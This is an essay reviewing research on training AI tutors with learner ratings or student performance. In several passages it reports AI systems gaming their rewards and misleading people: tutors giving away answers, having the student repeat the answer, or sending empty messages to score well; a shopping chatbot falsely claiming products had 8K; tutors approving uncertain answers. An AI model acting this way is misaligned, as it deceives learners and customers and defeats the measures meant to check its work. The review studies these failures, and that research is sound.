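Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, in conversation with a simulated student. The student was another small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which didn't change during training. The two discussed a maths problem for up to 16 turns, and the student then tried the same problem several times with the conversation still in front of it. The tutor's reward was

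r = (share of the student's attempts that were correct) − λ if a judge rejected the conversation.

The judges were also language models. They rejected conversations in which the tutor gave away the answer or wasn't helpful in guiding the student.

Suppose giving the answer away leads to success 95% of the time and good hints lead to success 65% of the time. Without the penalty λ, giving the answer away earns 0.95 and hints earn 0.65. With λ = 0.75, giving it away earns only 0.20. The experiment followed the same pattern.

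| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained without a penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor that nearly always gave away the solution was the best of the four when judged only by the student's success. The penalty for giving away solutions fixes most of this problem, but the tutor still gives them away if the penalty is too small, and may withhold help that a struggling student needs if it is too large.

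A better test would be one that the student can't pass just by being told the answer. In a follow-up study, *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) gave the simulated student a new problem that needed the same method but had different numbers or a different story. They also replaced everything the tutor had said with the word "hidden", so that the student could draw only on what it had written. The reward was the normalised gain, which is the student's improvement as a fraction of the most it could have improved. If the student solved the new problem 20% of the time before the conversation and 60% afterwards, the gain was (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5.

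They also added two gates. A conversation received a fixed penalty of −0.2 if a language model judged that the tutor had given away the solution, or that it had made a false statement, wrongly corrected the student or left a mistake uncorrected.

The gates were necessary, because when Macina and colleagues trained the smallest version of their tutor without them, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the gates. The student's gain was almost the same in both cases (0.23 and 0.25). The new test no longer rewarded the tutor for giving away the solution, but it didn't penalize this either, so training didn't discourage it.

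During development, the tutor also found ways around the test. One was to state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own turns, where the test left it visible. Another was to write empty messages and be rewarded for whatever the student worked out alone.

A reward that covers only the next problem also discourages teaching that helps students later. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and ask students to work independently. After training, the largest model's requests for independent work fell to zero, because its reward did not include anything after the next problem.

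### Simulated students and real ones

Simulated students make this kind of training practical. A typical run in *The Assistance Dilemma* uses 25,600 conversations (100 steps of 256 each), and the student attempts the test problem 16 times after each conversation. *StudentBench* measured learning gains in 2,383 people, a very large number for a tutoring experiment, and found AI tutoring statistically equivalent to expert human tutoring. Real test results are therefore available for comparing finished tutors, but they are scarce as a training signal.

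A simulated student is useful only if it learns as people do. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real students in maths tutoring conversations. Models that were only told to act like a student matched the real students poorly. Training on real conversations helped a lot, but the match was still limited.

Macina and colleagues used a weak model that makes its own mistakes, so it doesn't have to act confused. But it doesn't get tired or discouraged, or hold the misconceptions that children typically develop. It also doesn't learn as people do, since its weights stay fixed and any improvement comes from text in its context. A tutor could become very good at getting this model to write down useful steps without becoming much better at teaching people.

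Records of real mistakes may narrow the gap. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a simulator trained on students' records, which was then used to train a chess tutor. The tutor received a position and the wrong move a real student had made there, and it offered advice. The simulator then produced the student's revised move, and a chess program measured how much better the new move was. Training with this simulator produced a better tutor than training with GPT-5.4 in the role of the student. However, chess suits the method unusually well because a program can grade any move instantly, and the tutor's advantage was found only with simulated students.

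In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of AI tutors and found that many assess how well the tutor seems to teach. They found much less evidence of learning gains in people, especially on new kinds of problems or after a delay. For written explanations, the advantage of performance rewards over ratings remains a reasonable guess until someone trains one tutor on simulated students' success and another on ratings, then gives both tutors' real students the same delayed exam.

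### Asking again once the outcome is known

Ratings can also take performance into account if students rate the tutor after finding out how well they did. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this approach with chatbots that give advice. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. A chatbot can then earn a high rating by making people too optimistic. Once people know the outcome, the chatbot's words have much less influence on how they judge that outcome.

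The main setting was an online shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. During training, a larger language model played the customer, chose what to buy and compared pairs of conversations. It judged them either immediately after the conversation or after learning how the purchase turned out. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements learned to claim that televisions had 8K when they didn't. In the same situation, the one trained on later judgements said that none of them did.

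Two hundred people then used the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product. The researchers scored the true value of each decision as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

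| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | True value | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical. Someone who looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, even though the other chatbot's customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

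One of the simulated settings was advice on which online course to take. There too, training on immediate judgements raised satisfaction while the advice got worse. Recommending a course is very different from teaching it, and Liang and colleagues tested neither on people.

The method should carry over best when a student can connect the outcome to a particular claim. The shopper finds out directly that the television lacks 8K, but the statistics student finds out only that her answer about the pain survey was wrong. She may blame the tutor, or she may think she misread the question or misunderstood a good explanation. A platform could help by testing exactly what the tutor had just taught and showing her the explanation again before she rates it. It would still need an answer key to tell her she was wrong.

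### When false teaching passes the test

Performance rewards favour correct explanations only if the test exposes the errors in incorrect ones. Suppose the tutor tells the student that the satisfaction survey is ordinal because any survey question with words for answers is ordinal. The conclusion is right, but the rule is false. She applies the rule to the pain survey and gets it right, so the explanation earns the full reward. Adding more questions like the one about pain would not expose the error. The test would need a question with nominal answers, such as one about favourite colour.

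A student may also recover from bad teaching by working things out alone, and people sometimes improve on a test even after feedback that contains mistakes. The tutor then gets rewarded for the student's own work.

Something similar happened in Macina and colleagues' experiment. A separate language model scored the factual accuracy of each conversation from 1 to 5. The average was 4.19 with the two gates and 3.43 without them, while the student's gain on the new problem hardly changed. They trained each version only once, and the student was simulated, so the exact difference may not hold up. But the noticeably less accurate tutor earned nearly the same reward for its student's performance, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use that reward to make a tutor correct.

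The gate for factual errors is a practical answer. It again divides the judgement, with a checker deciding whether the teaching is true and the student's performance showing whether it works. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, used a similar division in a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Expert tutors read every message the AI drafted and revised it until they would have sent it themselves, and the researchers measured how well pupils then solved new problems on later topics. Pupils with this supervised tutoring solved 66.2% of the problems, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and because experts had vetted every message, the higher score is little evidence of what the AI would have taught without them.

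## Can learners tell a wrong explanation from a right one?

A student who studies alone with a chatbot has no expert to check its messages, as the pupils in the LearnLM trial did. The four positions differ largely over how well she can check them herself. Several studies have measured how much more readily learners accept right explanations than wrong ones, or something close to it, and their results differ widely.

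### What a novice has to go on

Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a person who only pretends to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked a version of this question: when two experts contradict each other, can a novice who knows too little to settle the matter still have good reason to trust one of them more?

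Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can check whether it is true, and esoteric if the novice can't. The statistics student can check that the satisfaction survey offers low, medium and high as answers, but the tutor's conclusion depends on the claim that a variable is nominal whenever its values are words, which she can't check. She therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, for which Goldman lists five sources.

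| Source of evidence | What it amounts to with an AI tutor |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The student usually hears one side, and it is fluent whether or not it is right |
| Agreement from other experts | A second chatbot may share the first one's mistakes |
| Appraisals and credentials | Test scores, or the school's decision to use the tutor |
| Interests and biases | Training may have rewarded the tutor for being liked |
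| Track record | Earlier answers that the student has since been able to check |

Goldman thinks a debate can give a novice indirect evidence of which expert knows more. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and gets no rebuttal in return, that expert probably knows more, even if the novice can't follow the details. Goldman puts much less weight on quick and smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Training on learner ratings creates a similar incentive, since it rewards a tutor for sounding right.

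Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for deciding whether to trust that expert. He argues that novices can use it even if they couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a student can check a tutor's answer once she opens the answer key or runs the code.

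This helps a student decide how far to trust a tutor, but it helps much less with training. Goldman's novice chooses between two experts, whereas in training, a student compares two answers from the same tutor. Both answers have the same credentials, interests and track record behind them, so most of the indirect evidence doesn't help her choose between them. Unless she looks for outside agreement, she has to rely on the argument itself, which she is least able to judge.

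### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested people who were still learning the material. They built an introductory statistics chatbot for a Coursera-style online course and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the course topics. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot whatever they liked.

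Participants had an online textbook and a search engine, every answer had a button for reporting problems, and they could earn a small bonus for reports. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from the university where Li works. Participants who were shown errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who were shown none.

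Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That saves an expert a lot of time, but a beginner knows too little to notice many conflicts, and some of what they believe may be wrong. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Those who trusted the chatbot less reported errors more often.

Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice accuracy fell more for women and participants with less prior knowledge when they encountered errors. A group can be more affected by errors without being worse at reporting them, so the two findings don't have to identify the same groups.

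Learners who didn't report an error wouldn't necessarily have rated it highly. They might have had doubts and moved on, or quietly corrected the mistake. The practice results give a rough idea of how often this could have happened. Suppose that learners who saw through an error did as well as those who met none, about 63%, and that learners who believed it never solved the problem. Since learners who met errors averaged 27.5%, they would have seen through 27.5/63 of the errors, or about 44%. If believers sometimes got the problem right anyway, the share was lower. On these assumptions, learners saw through between 15% and 44% of the errors. The study was also quasi-experimental, so people who met errors may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, although the researchers used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of the errors.

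Even a 15% reporting rate could be useful for training if learners reported correct answers as wrong much less often, but Stevens News gives no figure for false reports.

Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered participants' belief in their own ability (self-efficacy). A thumbs-up for the explanation wouldn't show this, but a learner's rating of how confident she is that she could now solve such a problem might, at least if she has already tried a few.

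### Feedback that was wrong every time

Learners look more capable in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. All four groups worked on the same twelve maths problems. Three received feedback written by a language model, which was never wrong for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth group received no feedback.

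The more often the feedback was wrong, the less accurate learners thought it was. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Learners' ratings of accuracy therefore contained some information about whether the feedback was correct, which supports the case for training on ratings.

Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always right or always wrong, and both groups gained more than the group without feedback. The always-wrong group also spent more time on the problems and was more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result. The tests before and after used the same questions, so some of the improvement may have come from memory. But the group without feedback had the same advantage, so memory doesn't explain why the other groups gained more.

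Only the group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not show a significant gain. With about 63 people per group, this may be due to chance. Or this kind of feedback may be the hardest to use, because learners can neither rely on it nor ignore it.

The most interesting measure for learner ratings is how useful people found the feedback, but Steinbach and colleagues' extended abstract contradicts itself on this. In one place it reports that the always-wrong feedback seemed more useful than the other two kinds, and in another that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The second version fits better with the contrast the abstract later draws between learning gains and impressions, but that isn't enough to settle which is correct. The experiment therefore shows that learners can mark down wrong feedback when they rate its accuracy, but not whether they do so when they rate its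 helpfulness, which is what most platforms ask about.

The contrast with the statistics chatbot makes sense because learners eventually notice feedback that is wrong every time, whereas Li's participants saw errors from a chatbot they had reason to trust. The accuracy result also compares groups of learners who received different feedback. Training requires the same learner to rate a tutor's occasional wrong message below its right ones, which is harder.

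### Students who already know some of the subject

Two small studies had students judge right and wrong AI output directly, which gives both of the approval rates that matter for training.

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics problems with GPT-5.1's answers and brief reasons. Two of the answers were wrong. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, gave 11 first-year computer science students in Barcelona four pieces of code with GPT-4 Turbo's feedback and asked whether the feedback on each identified real errors. The two programming problems were to check whether any rotation of a word is a palindrome (AAB can be rotated to ABA) and to compress a text like AAABB into A3B2.

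| Task | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 89.5% | 5.3% | +84 points |
| Electricity and magnetism | 68.4% | 10.5% | +58 points |
| Feedback on the rotation problem | 100% | 33% | +67 points |
| Feedback on the compression problem | 50% | 60% | −10 points |

Three of the four differences are large and positive. Ratings like the engineering students' would make an excellent training signal. The students were a little too suspicious, rejecting 21.1% of the correct answers and accepting only 7.9% of the wrong ones.

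But those students had taken or were taking a course on the topic, so many could work out the answer themselves and compare. The survey also asked beforehand how good they were at detecting AI errors, which must have made them warier than learners usually are when they read a tutor's explanation. Deutsch and Oca found that frequent users of AI were worse at the task (a rank correlation of −0.36), and that students who were more confident that they could detect errors may have been worse too (−0.30, which could be chance).

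Feedback on the compression problem was harder to judge. In the wrong case, the code already worked and the feedback described problems that did not exist. Six of ten students believed it and rated its usefulness 3.7 out of 5 on average. In the right case, the feedback found some of the real errors but not all, and the five students who believed it gave it an average of only 3.0. Training on these ratings would reward the false feedback. With ten students per case, the results could easily have come out the other way, but they give little evidence that students could tell the two apart.

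Students who judged the feedback correctly had often run the code. Others thought a piece of wrong feedback looked "perfect", and some distrusted feedback because it was confusing or contained no code. Running the code lets novices check a claim they otherwise couldn't judge (in Goldman's terms, it makes an esoteric claim exoteric). The other reasons concern only how the feedback reads.

A result from physics is less encouraging but also rests on few cases. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students rated the correctness of AI feedback from 1 to 5. Correct feedback averaged 4.3 in 27 cases and incorrect feedback averaged 4.0 in 9 cases, which is not a significant difference. With so few cases, only a gap of about one point would likely have been significant. Students may have been unable to see the errors, or they may have had a modest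 ability to do so, which would be quite useful over thousands of ratings.

Sometimes a learner needs to know only one thing independently to question a wrong explanation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a conversation in which ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11 and the student asked whether it wasn't 12.167. Another student, who was counting subsets that overlap two given sets, asked whether the 6 that belonged to both sets affected the answer, which it did. That student may well not have known the right answer, but noticed a detail that the explanation had skipped. These exchanges are illustrations, so they don't show how often students catch such errors.

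### Mistakes that agree with the student

A tutor that comments on a student's work can be wrong by rejecting a correct answer or by approving a wrong one. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, calls the first a false error and the second a missed error. In its example of a missed error, the student writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot congratulates her.

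*Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes earlier research which found that students have more trouble noticing when feedback misses an error than when it marks correct work as wrong. A student who is told that her wrong answer is right is pleased and has no reason to check it, whereas if she is told that her correct proof is wrong, she has a reason to look again and may well object.

The asymmetry matters for training because ratings miss some kinds of error more than others. Suppose a tutor can't tell whether a student's answer is right, and that half of such answers are. It will be wrong half the time whether it always approves them or always rejects them. But if it approves them, nearly all students press thumbs-up, whereas if it rejects them, the students it wrongly rejects complain and the ones it rightly rejects may not be pleased either. Ratings would therefore push this tutor towards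 approving whatever it is unsure about. This is close to the sycophancy that Kasneci and Kasneci measured, but it can happen without anyone putting pressure on the tutor.

### How length, tone and layout affect trust

Features unrelated to correctness can affect whether learners accept an explanation. Deutsch and Oca cite a 2024 study by Kabir and others of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. More than half of the answers were wrong, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human answers because the explanations were clear and had a professional tone.

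Layout has a similar effect. In *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, 86% of participants said that unstructured answers were harder to understand, and they rated emoji 4.61 out of 5 for helping them understand. Inconsistent formatting lowered trust but did not affect how well participants did the task. A tutor trained on such ratings would probably learn to use headings and emoji.

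*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked up information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, a warmer tone had no significant effect on whether people ended up with the right answer, but trust did. The odds of a right answer fell by about 31% for each additional unit of trust on the study's scale, and rose by about 51% for each unit of experience with how chatbots work. These people wanted facts and were not studying a subject, but Li's participants showed the same pattern with trust.

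Learners are also less impressed by length than studies that use language models as judges suggest. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compared learners' ratings with those of language models simulating learners, and found that the models often gave higher scores to feedback that covered everything in detail. The models also gave higher scores to feedback with arrows and symbols. A developer who replaces learners with simulated ones may therefore get a tutor that is even wordier than one trained on real learners' ratings.

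A long explanation can still hide a mistake. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that people noticed more logical errors when the chatbot wrote less. This is a good reason to keep explanations short even if nobody trains on ratings.

### What tutors still get wrong

Older AI tutors made so many mistakes that learners must have met them often. In an experiment published in 2024 and reported by KQED, ChatGPT's methods and answers in algebra and statistics were wrong about a third of the time. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, 2025) found that 90% of the maths tutoring dialogues in one evaluation gave high-quality support, but only 56.6% were entirely correct. Students can see that support much more easily than they can see the mistakes.

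False statements by AI tutors have since become rare in school maths. In the LearnLM trial, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the supervising tutors flagged factual errors in 5 of 3,617 drafted messages, or about 0.1%, though they may have missed others. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3, and another contained a stray phrase in Chinese.

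Understanding what a student is thinking remains harder, particularly when her answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3, so the answer is −3 because there are negatives. Her answer is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is actually 3.

Researchers tested whether models can detect flawed reasoning behind right answers, using pupils' answers and explanations from the British maths platform Eedi. Experts had labelled 343 of 20,964 responses as right answers with flawed reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of the 61 such cases in the test, and a small model trained for the task caught 57%. Letting Gemini reason for longer did not help. Newer models may do better, but false alarms are also a problem. In 1,000 responses, about 16 would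 be right answers with flawed reasoning. Gemini would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag nearly 60 other responses.

The student can hardly catch this kind of failure. Her answer matches the answer key, the tutor tells her it is right, and the flaw is in a belief she already holds. She will rate the reply highly, and it will also score well on an automatic check of only the final answer.

Changing the question is sometimes easier than fixing the tutor. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases that Imran and Bulathwela studied, because in both a common mistake happens to produce the right number. If the question were (−5) − (−8) instead, the false rule would produce a wrong answer, which would show the student that the rule is false.

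### Why rarer errors make ratings less informative

A better tutor makes fewer errors for learners to notice. Suppose learners complain about 15% of wrong answers, the rate at which Li's participants reported errors, and about 2% of correct ones, an invented figure. The second column of the table gives the share of complaints that concern a real error.

Training often compares several answers to the same question, and ratings can favour correctness only if some of those answers are right and some are wrong. The last column gives the chance that a set of eight answers includes both, assuming errors occur at random.

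| Answers that are wrong | Complaints about a real error | Eight answers include both right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 94% |
| 7% | 36% | 44% |
| 1% | 7% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

With the weakest tutor, most complaints concern real errors, and nearly every comparison could help train it to be correct. With the best tutor, more than 99% of complaints are false alarms or concern something else, such as clarity. In more than 99% of its comparisons, all eight answers are right, so ratings can only favour the clearest or most pleasant one. Those comparisons may well improve the teaching and do no direct harm to correctness, but they provide almost no information about it.

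Errors don't really occur at random, which makes the problem with ratings worse. Before their survey, Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, 100 times each. It answered eleven correctly every time, but on two others it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times. On questions like those two, all eight answers would be wrong in the same way, so even a perfect rater would have no right answer to prefer.

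Learners may also get worse at noticing errors as the tutor improves. A student who has checked fifty answers and found them all correct has good reason to stop checking, since finding a rare error would take too much time. Both Li's study and *The Decision to Verify* link higher trust with missing more errors. If trust grows as the tutor improves, the false approval rate would rise as errors became rarer, so a developer can't assume that a detection rate measured on a bad tutor applies to a good one.

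### Helping learners check

If learners miss errors partly because of how chatbots write, changing the writing might help. In their 2026 study, Li and her colleagues tried two changes in a science and maths course, making the chatbot less wordy and having it always express uncertainty. Shorter answers helped people notice faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. Always expressing uncertainty reduced the number of wrong answers people adopted but had mixed effects on learning.

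A tutor that hedges about everything doesn't help a student tell which answers to doubt. She can trust all of its answers less, but then she will also reject some correct ones. Hedges are more useful if they appear mainly when the tutor is likely to be wrong. A developer would have to prevent training on ratings from removing these hedges, though, since learners may prefer a confident guess to an honest "I'm not sure", as in Lang and colleagues' analysis.

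Teaching people about AI errors works in some situations and not in others. After Li, Liu and colleagues gave school students a lesson on false statements by chatbots, the students took many more precautions when looking for facts, but hardly more when looking for citations.

Another option is to give the student a second expert, as Goldman's novice has. A second model could criticise the tutor's explanation, or two models could argue for "ordinal" and "nominal" while the student decides. A good critic can turn a claim she can't check into one she can. For example, it might ask her whether the survey's answers could just as well be listed as medium, low and high. She can see without any statistics that something would be lost, and from there she can easily see that the order matters.

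A critic can also persuade students to reject correct answers. The engineering students rejected about a fifth of correct answers even without a critic, so a trial would need to count false rejections as well as false approvals. Training the critic on students' verdicts would recreate the original problem, because the critic could also learn to persuade students by sounding right. Developers could reward the critic for asking questions whose answers students can check themselves, since those questions help most.

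Li suggests to teachers that students might do better to use chatbots once they know the basics, for instance when revising for an exam, than when they first meet a concept. The same advice could apply to collecting ratings. Students who are revising can judge correctness better than beginners can, as the engineering students did, so their ratings should be a better guide to it. But they may no longer remember what confused them in the first week.

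## Does feeling helped go with having learned?

Suppose the tutor correctly tells the statistics student that the satisfaction survey variable is ordinal because low, medium and high have an order, and adds that the gaps between them need not be equal. She follows the explanation and presses thumbs-up. A week later she gets an exam question about runners' finishing positions (first, second, third) and calls the variable numerical, because positions are numbers. The explanation was correct, so neither she nor an expert would have found an error in it. She felt that she had learned the distinction after learning only one example of it.

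A learner's rating could still be useful if the explanations that make students feel they have learned usually teach them more than other explanations do. Researchers have compared how much students feel they have learned with how much they actually learned, in laboratories and lecture halls and, more recently, in studies of AI tutors.

### Why an easy explanation feels like learning

Psychologists call an unfounded sense of having learned something an illusion of competence. In *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, Koriat and Bjork (2005) had people study pairs of words and predict how likely they were to recall the second word on seeing the first. People were especially overconfident about pairs whose connection is obvious only when both words are in view. "Cheese" and "cheddar" would be such a pair. They seem easy to remember when seen together, but someone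 who later sees only "cheese" may think of milk, mice or pizza.

Koriat and Bjork traced the mistake to the difference between studying and taking a test. During study the answer appears next to the question, and people find it hard to imagine how the question will look without it. Someone reading a tutor's explanation is in the same position. She rates the explanation while she can see the problem, the steps and the answer together, but on the test she will see only the problem.

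Fluency, the ease with which something reads or comes to mind, adds to the illusion because people take ease as a sign that they know the material. Even so, researchers who test AI tutors with students mostly ask the students how it went. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) looked at ten recent computational linguistics papers that tested such systems with real students. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of what they had learned.

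The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that feeling clear about something also affects when people stop investigating it. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people take the feeling as a sign that they have thought about a matter enough. This is usually reasonable, because people who understand a subject do see how its parts connect and can easily explain new cases. But if someone can produce the feeling without the understanding, people will stop inquiring before they find the flaws. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which explain a great deal with one simple story, and numerical scores, which make complicated matters look settled.

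Nguyen mainly worries about people who exploit the feeling on purpose. Training on ratings could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, since it favours whatever earns a thumbs-up. Even when the explanation is true, the student may stop too early. If she had felt less sure about ordinal variables, she might have tried an example of her own and found that she couldn't classify the runners.

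This argument gives a reason why the feeling could mislead learners, but it doesn't show how often that happens. In *AXIS*, the higher-rated explanations also produced more confidence and larger gains.

### Four kinds of feedback on the same problems

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had people rate the feedback they received and then tested them. They recruited 400 American adults online who had all failed to write a simple constraint equation in a screening problem. In that problem, a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure along a river, and the river side needs no fence. A correct answer is x + 2y = 200.

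The participants then attempted three practice problems, about a yard with a gate, a yard with internal dividers, and a pen built from two materials at different prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt:

- the correct equation and nothing more;
- the equation with a prepared explanation and a diagram;
- the same material plus, after a mistake, two or three sentences about that mistake, written on the spot by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash;
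- Socratic tutoring, in which Gemini withheld the answer and asked leading questions until the person found it, or gave the answer after six replies.

Before the test, participants rated on a six-point scale how helpful the feedback had been and how well the instruction had prepared them. The test had three harder versions of the practice problems, one problem like the farmer's, and one that combined several features.

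| Feedback | Helpful | Prepared me well | Practised skills | Combined problem | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 4.18 | 3.80 | 41% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Prepared explanation | 4.43 | 3.85 | 48% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Personalised explanation | 4.77 | 4.14 | 42% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutoring | 5.03 | 4.67 | 54% | 42% | 13.3 |

Asher and colleagues compared the bare answer with the other three conditions combined. People in those three conditions rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective, but scored only 0.19 standard deviations higher on the practised skills, a difference that could be chance (p = .094). The Socratic group accounts for much of this average. The two written explanations alone beat the bare answer by about a third of a standard deviation in rated helpfulness and about a tenth in test scores.

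The explanations may still have taught something. The estimated gain for the three conditions together was about 7 percentage points, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 15. People clearly liked having an explanation, but any benefit to their scores was too small or too variable to detect with 400 participants.

Ratings matched learning better for Socratic tutoring. People rated it 0.34 standard deviations more effective than the two written explanations and felt 0.52 standard deviations better prepared. They also scored 0.24 standard deviations (9 percentage points) higher on the practised skills. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, so they weren't looking for this result, but it only just reached significance (p = .048) and didn't extend to the other two test problems.

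A developer choosing among all four by ratings would therefore have picked the one that taught the most, but a developer whose tutor could only write explanations might have chosen badly. People rated the personalised explanations higher than the prepared ones (4.77 against 4.43, p = .052) but scored lower after them (42% against 48%, p = .261). Either difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people learned more from the explanations they rated higher.

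Across individuals, scores on the practised skills correlated at 0.26 with ratings of helpfulness and at 0.31 with feeling well prepared. However, people who solved the practice problems at the first attempt tended to feel well prepared and to do well on the test, whatever feedback they saw. Adjusting for the number of problems people solved at the first attempt reduces both correlations to about 0.15, based on the correlations that Asher and colleagues published. This adjustment may remove a little too much, since good feedback on one practice problem can help with the next. Helpfulness correlated more strongly, at 0.62, with how interesting people found the session.

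Training a tutor requires knowing which explanation teaches more, and a correlation between ratings and learning across students is poor evidence of that. The correlation could be positive even if every explanation taught equally well, because able students could both learn more and give higher ratings.

### When effort feels like failure

Socratic tutoring took almost twice as long as the other kinds of feedback, yet people found it less frustrating than written explanations. In a well-known classroom experiment, by contrast, harder work made students feel worse.

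The physics experiment in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* compared a passive class with an active class that was otherwise nearly identical. In the passive class, an experienced and highly rated instructor presented the solutions to a set of problems. In the active class, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor went through them. Both classes had the same content and handouts, and the instructor didn't try to persuade students that either method was better. The 149 students swapped methods for a second topic, so each experienced both.

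Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A developer who trained a tutor on preference ratings between the two methods would have steered it towards the one that taught less, even though neither contained mistakes.

Louis Deslauriers, who led the study, told The Hechinger Report that students who hear a superstar lecturer feel they are learning but won't remember the material an hour later (*College students often don't know when they're learning*). Students the researchers interviewed said the active classes felt disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

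That worry may explain why Asher's participants reacted so differently. Socratic tutoring also made people struggle, but the tutor kept working on each mistake with them and helped them reach the correct equation after 131 of 206 errors. Participants who resolved more of their errors felt better prepared, were less frustrated and scored higher. The physics students struggled but saw less success. This explanation is only plausible, because the two experiments differ in many other ways and Gemini's warm tone could account for some of the higher ratings.

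Experience may also narrow the gap between feeling helped and having learned. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*, students can discover the value of active learning over a semester, although their learning may suffer in the early weeks. Ratings are therefore probably least reliable when students have just met a demanding method. If a developer switches a tutor from giving answers to asking questions and compares ratings a few days later, the new ratings would come from students at this stage.

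### What student evaluations of teachers measure

Universities have asked students to rate their teachers for decades, so these ratings provide the oldest and largest body of evidence on this question. Much of it comes from multisection studies, in which many groups take the same course with different teachers and sit the same exam. If students can recognise good teaching, the groups with highly rated teachers should do better. A 1981 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results, and defenders of student evaluations relied on it for many years.

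Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, re-examined earlier studies of the correlation between students' ratings and their learning. Small studies had found moderate or large correlations, while large studies had found little or none. This pattern is a typical sign that small studies were published mainly when they found a correlation. Their own meta-analysis of 97 multisection studies found no significant relationship between ratings and learning.

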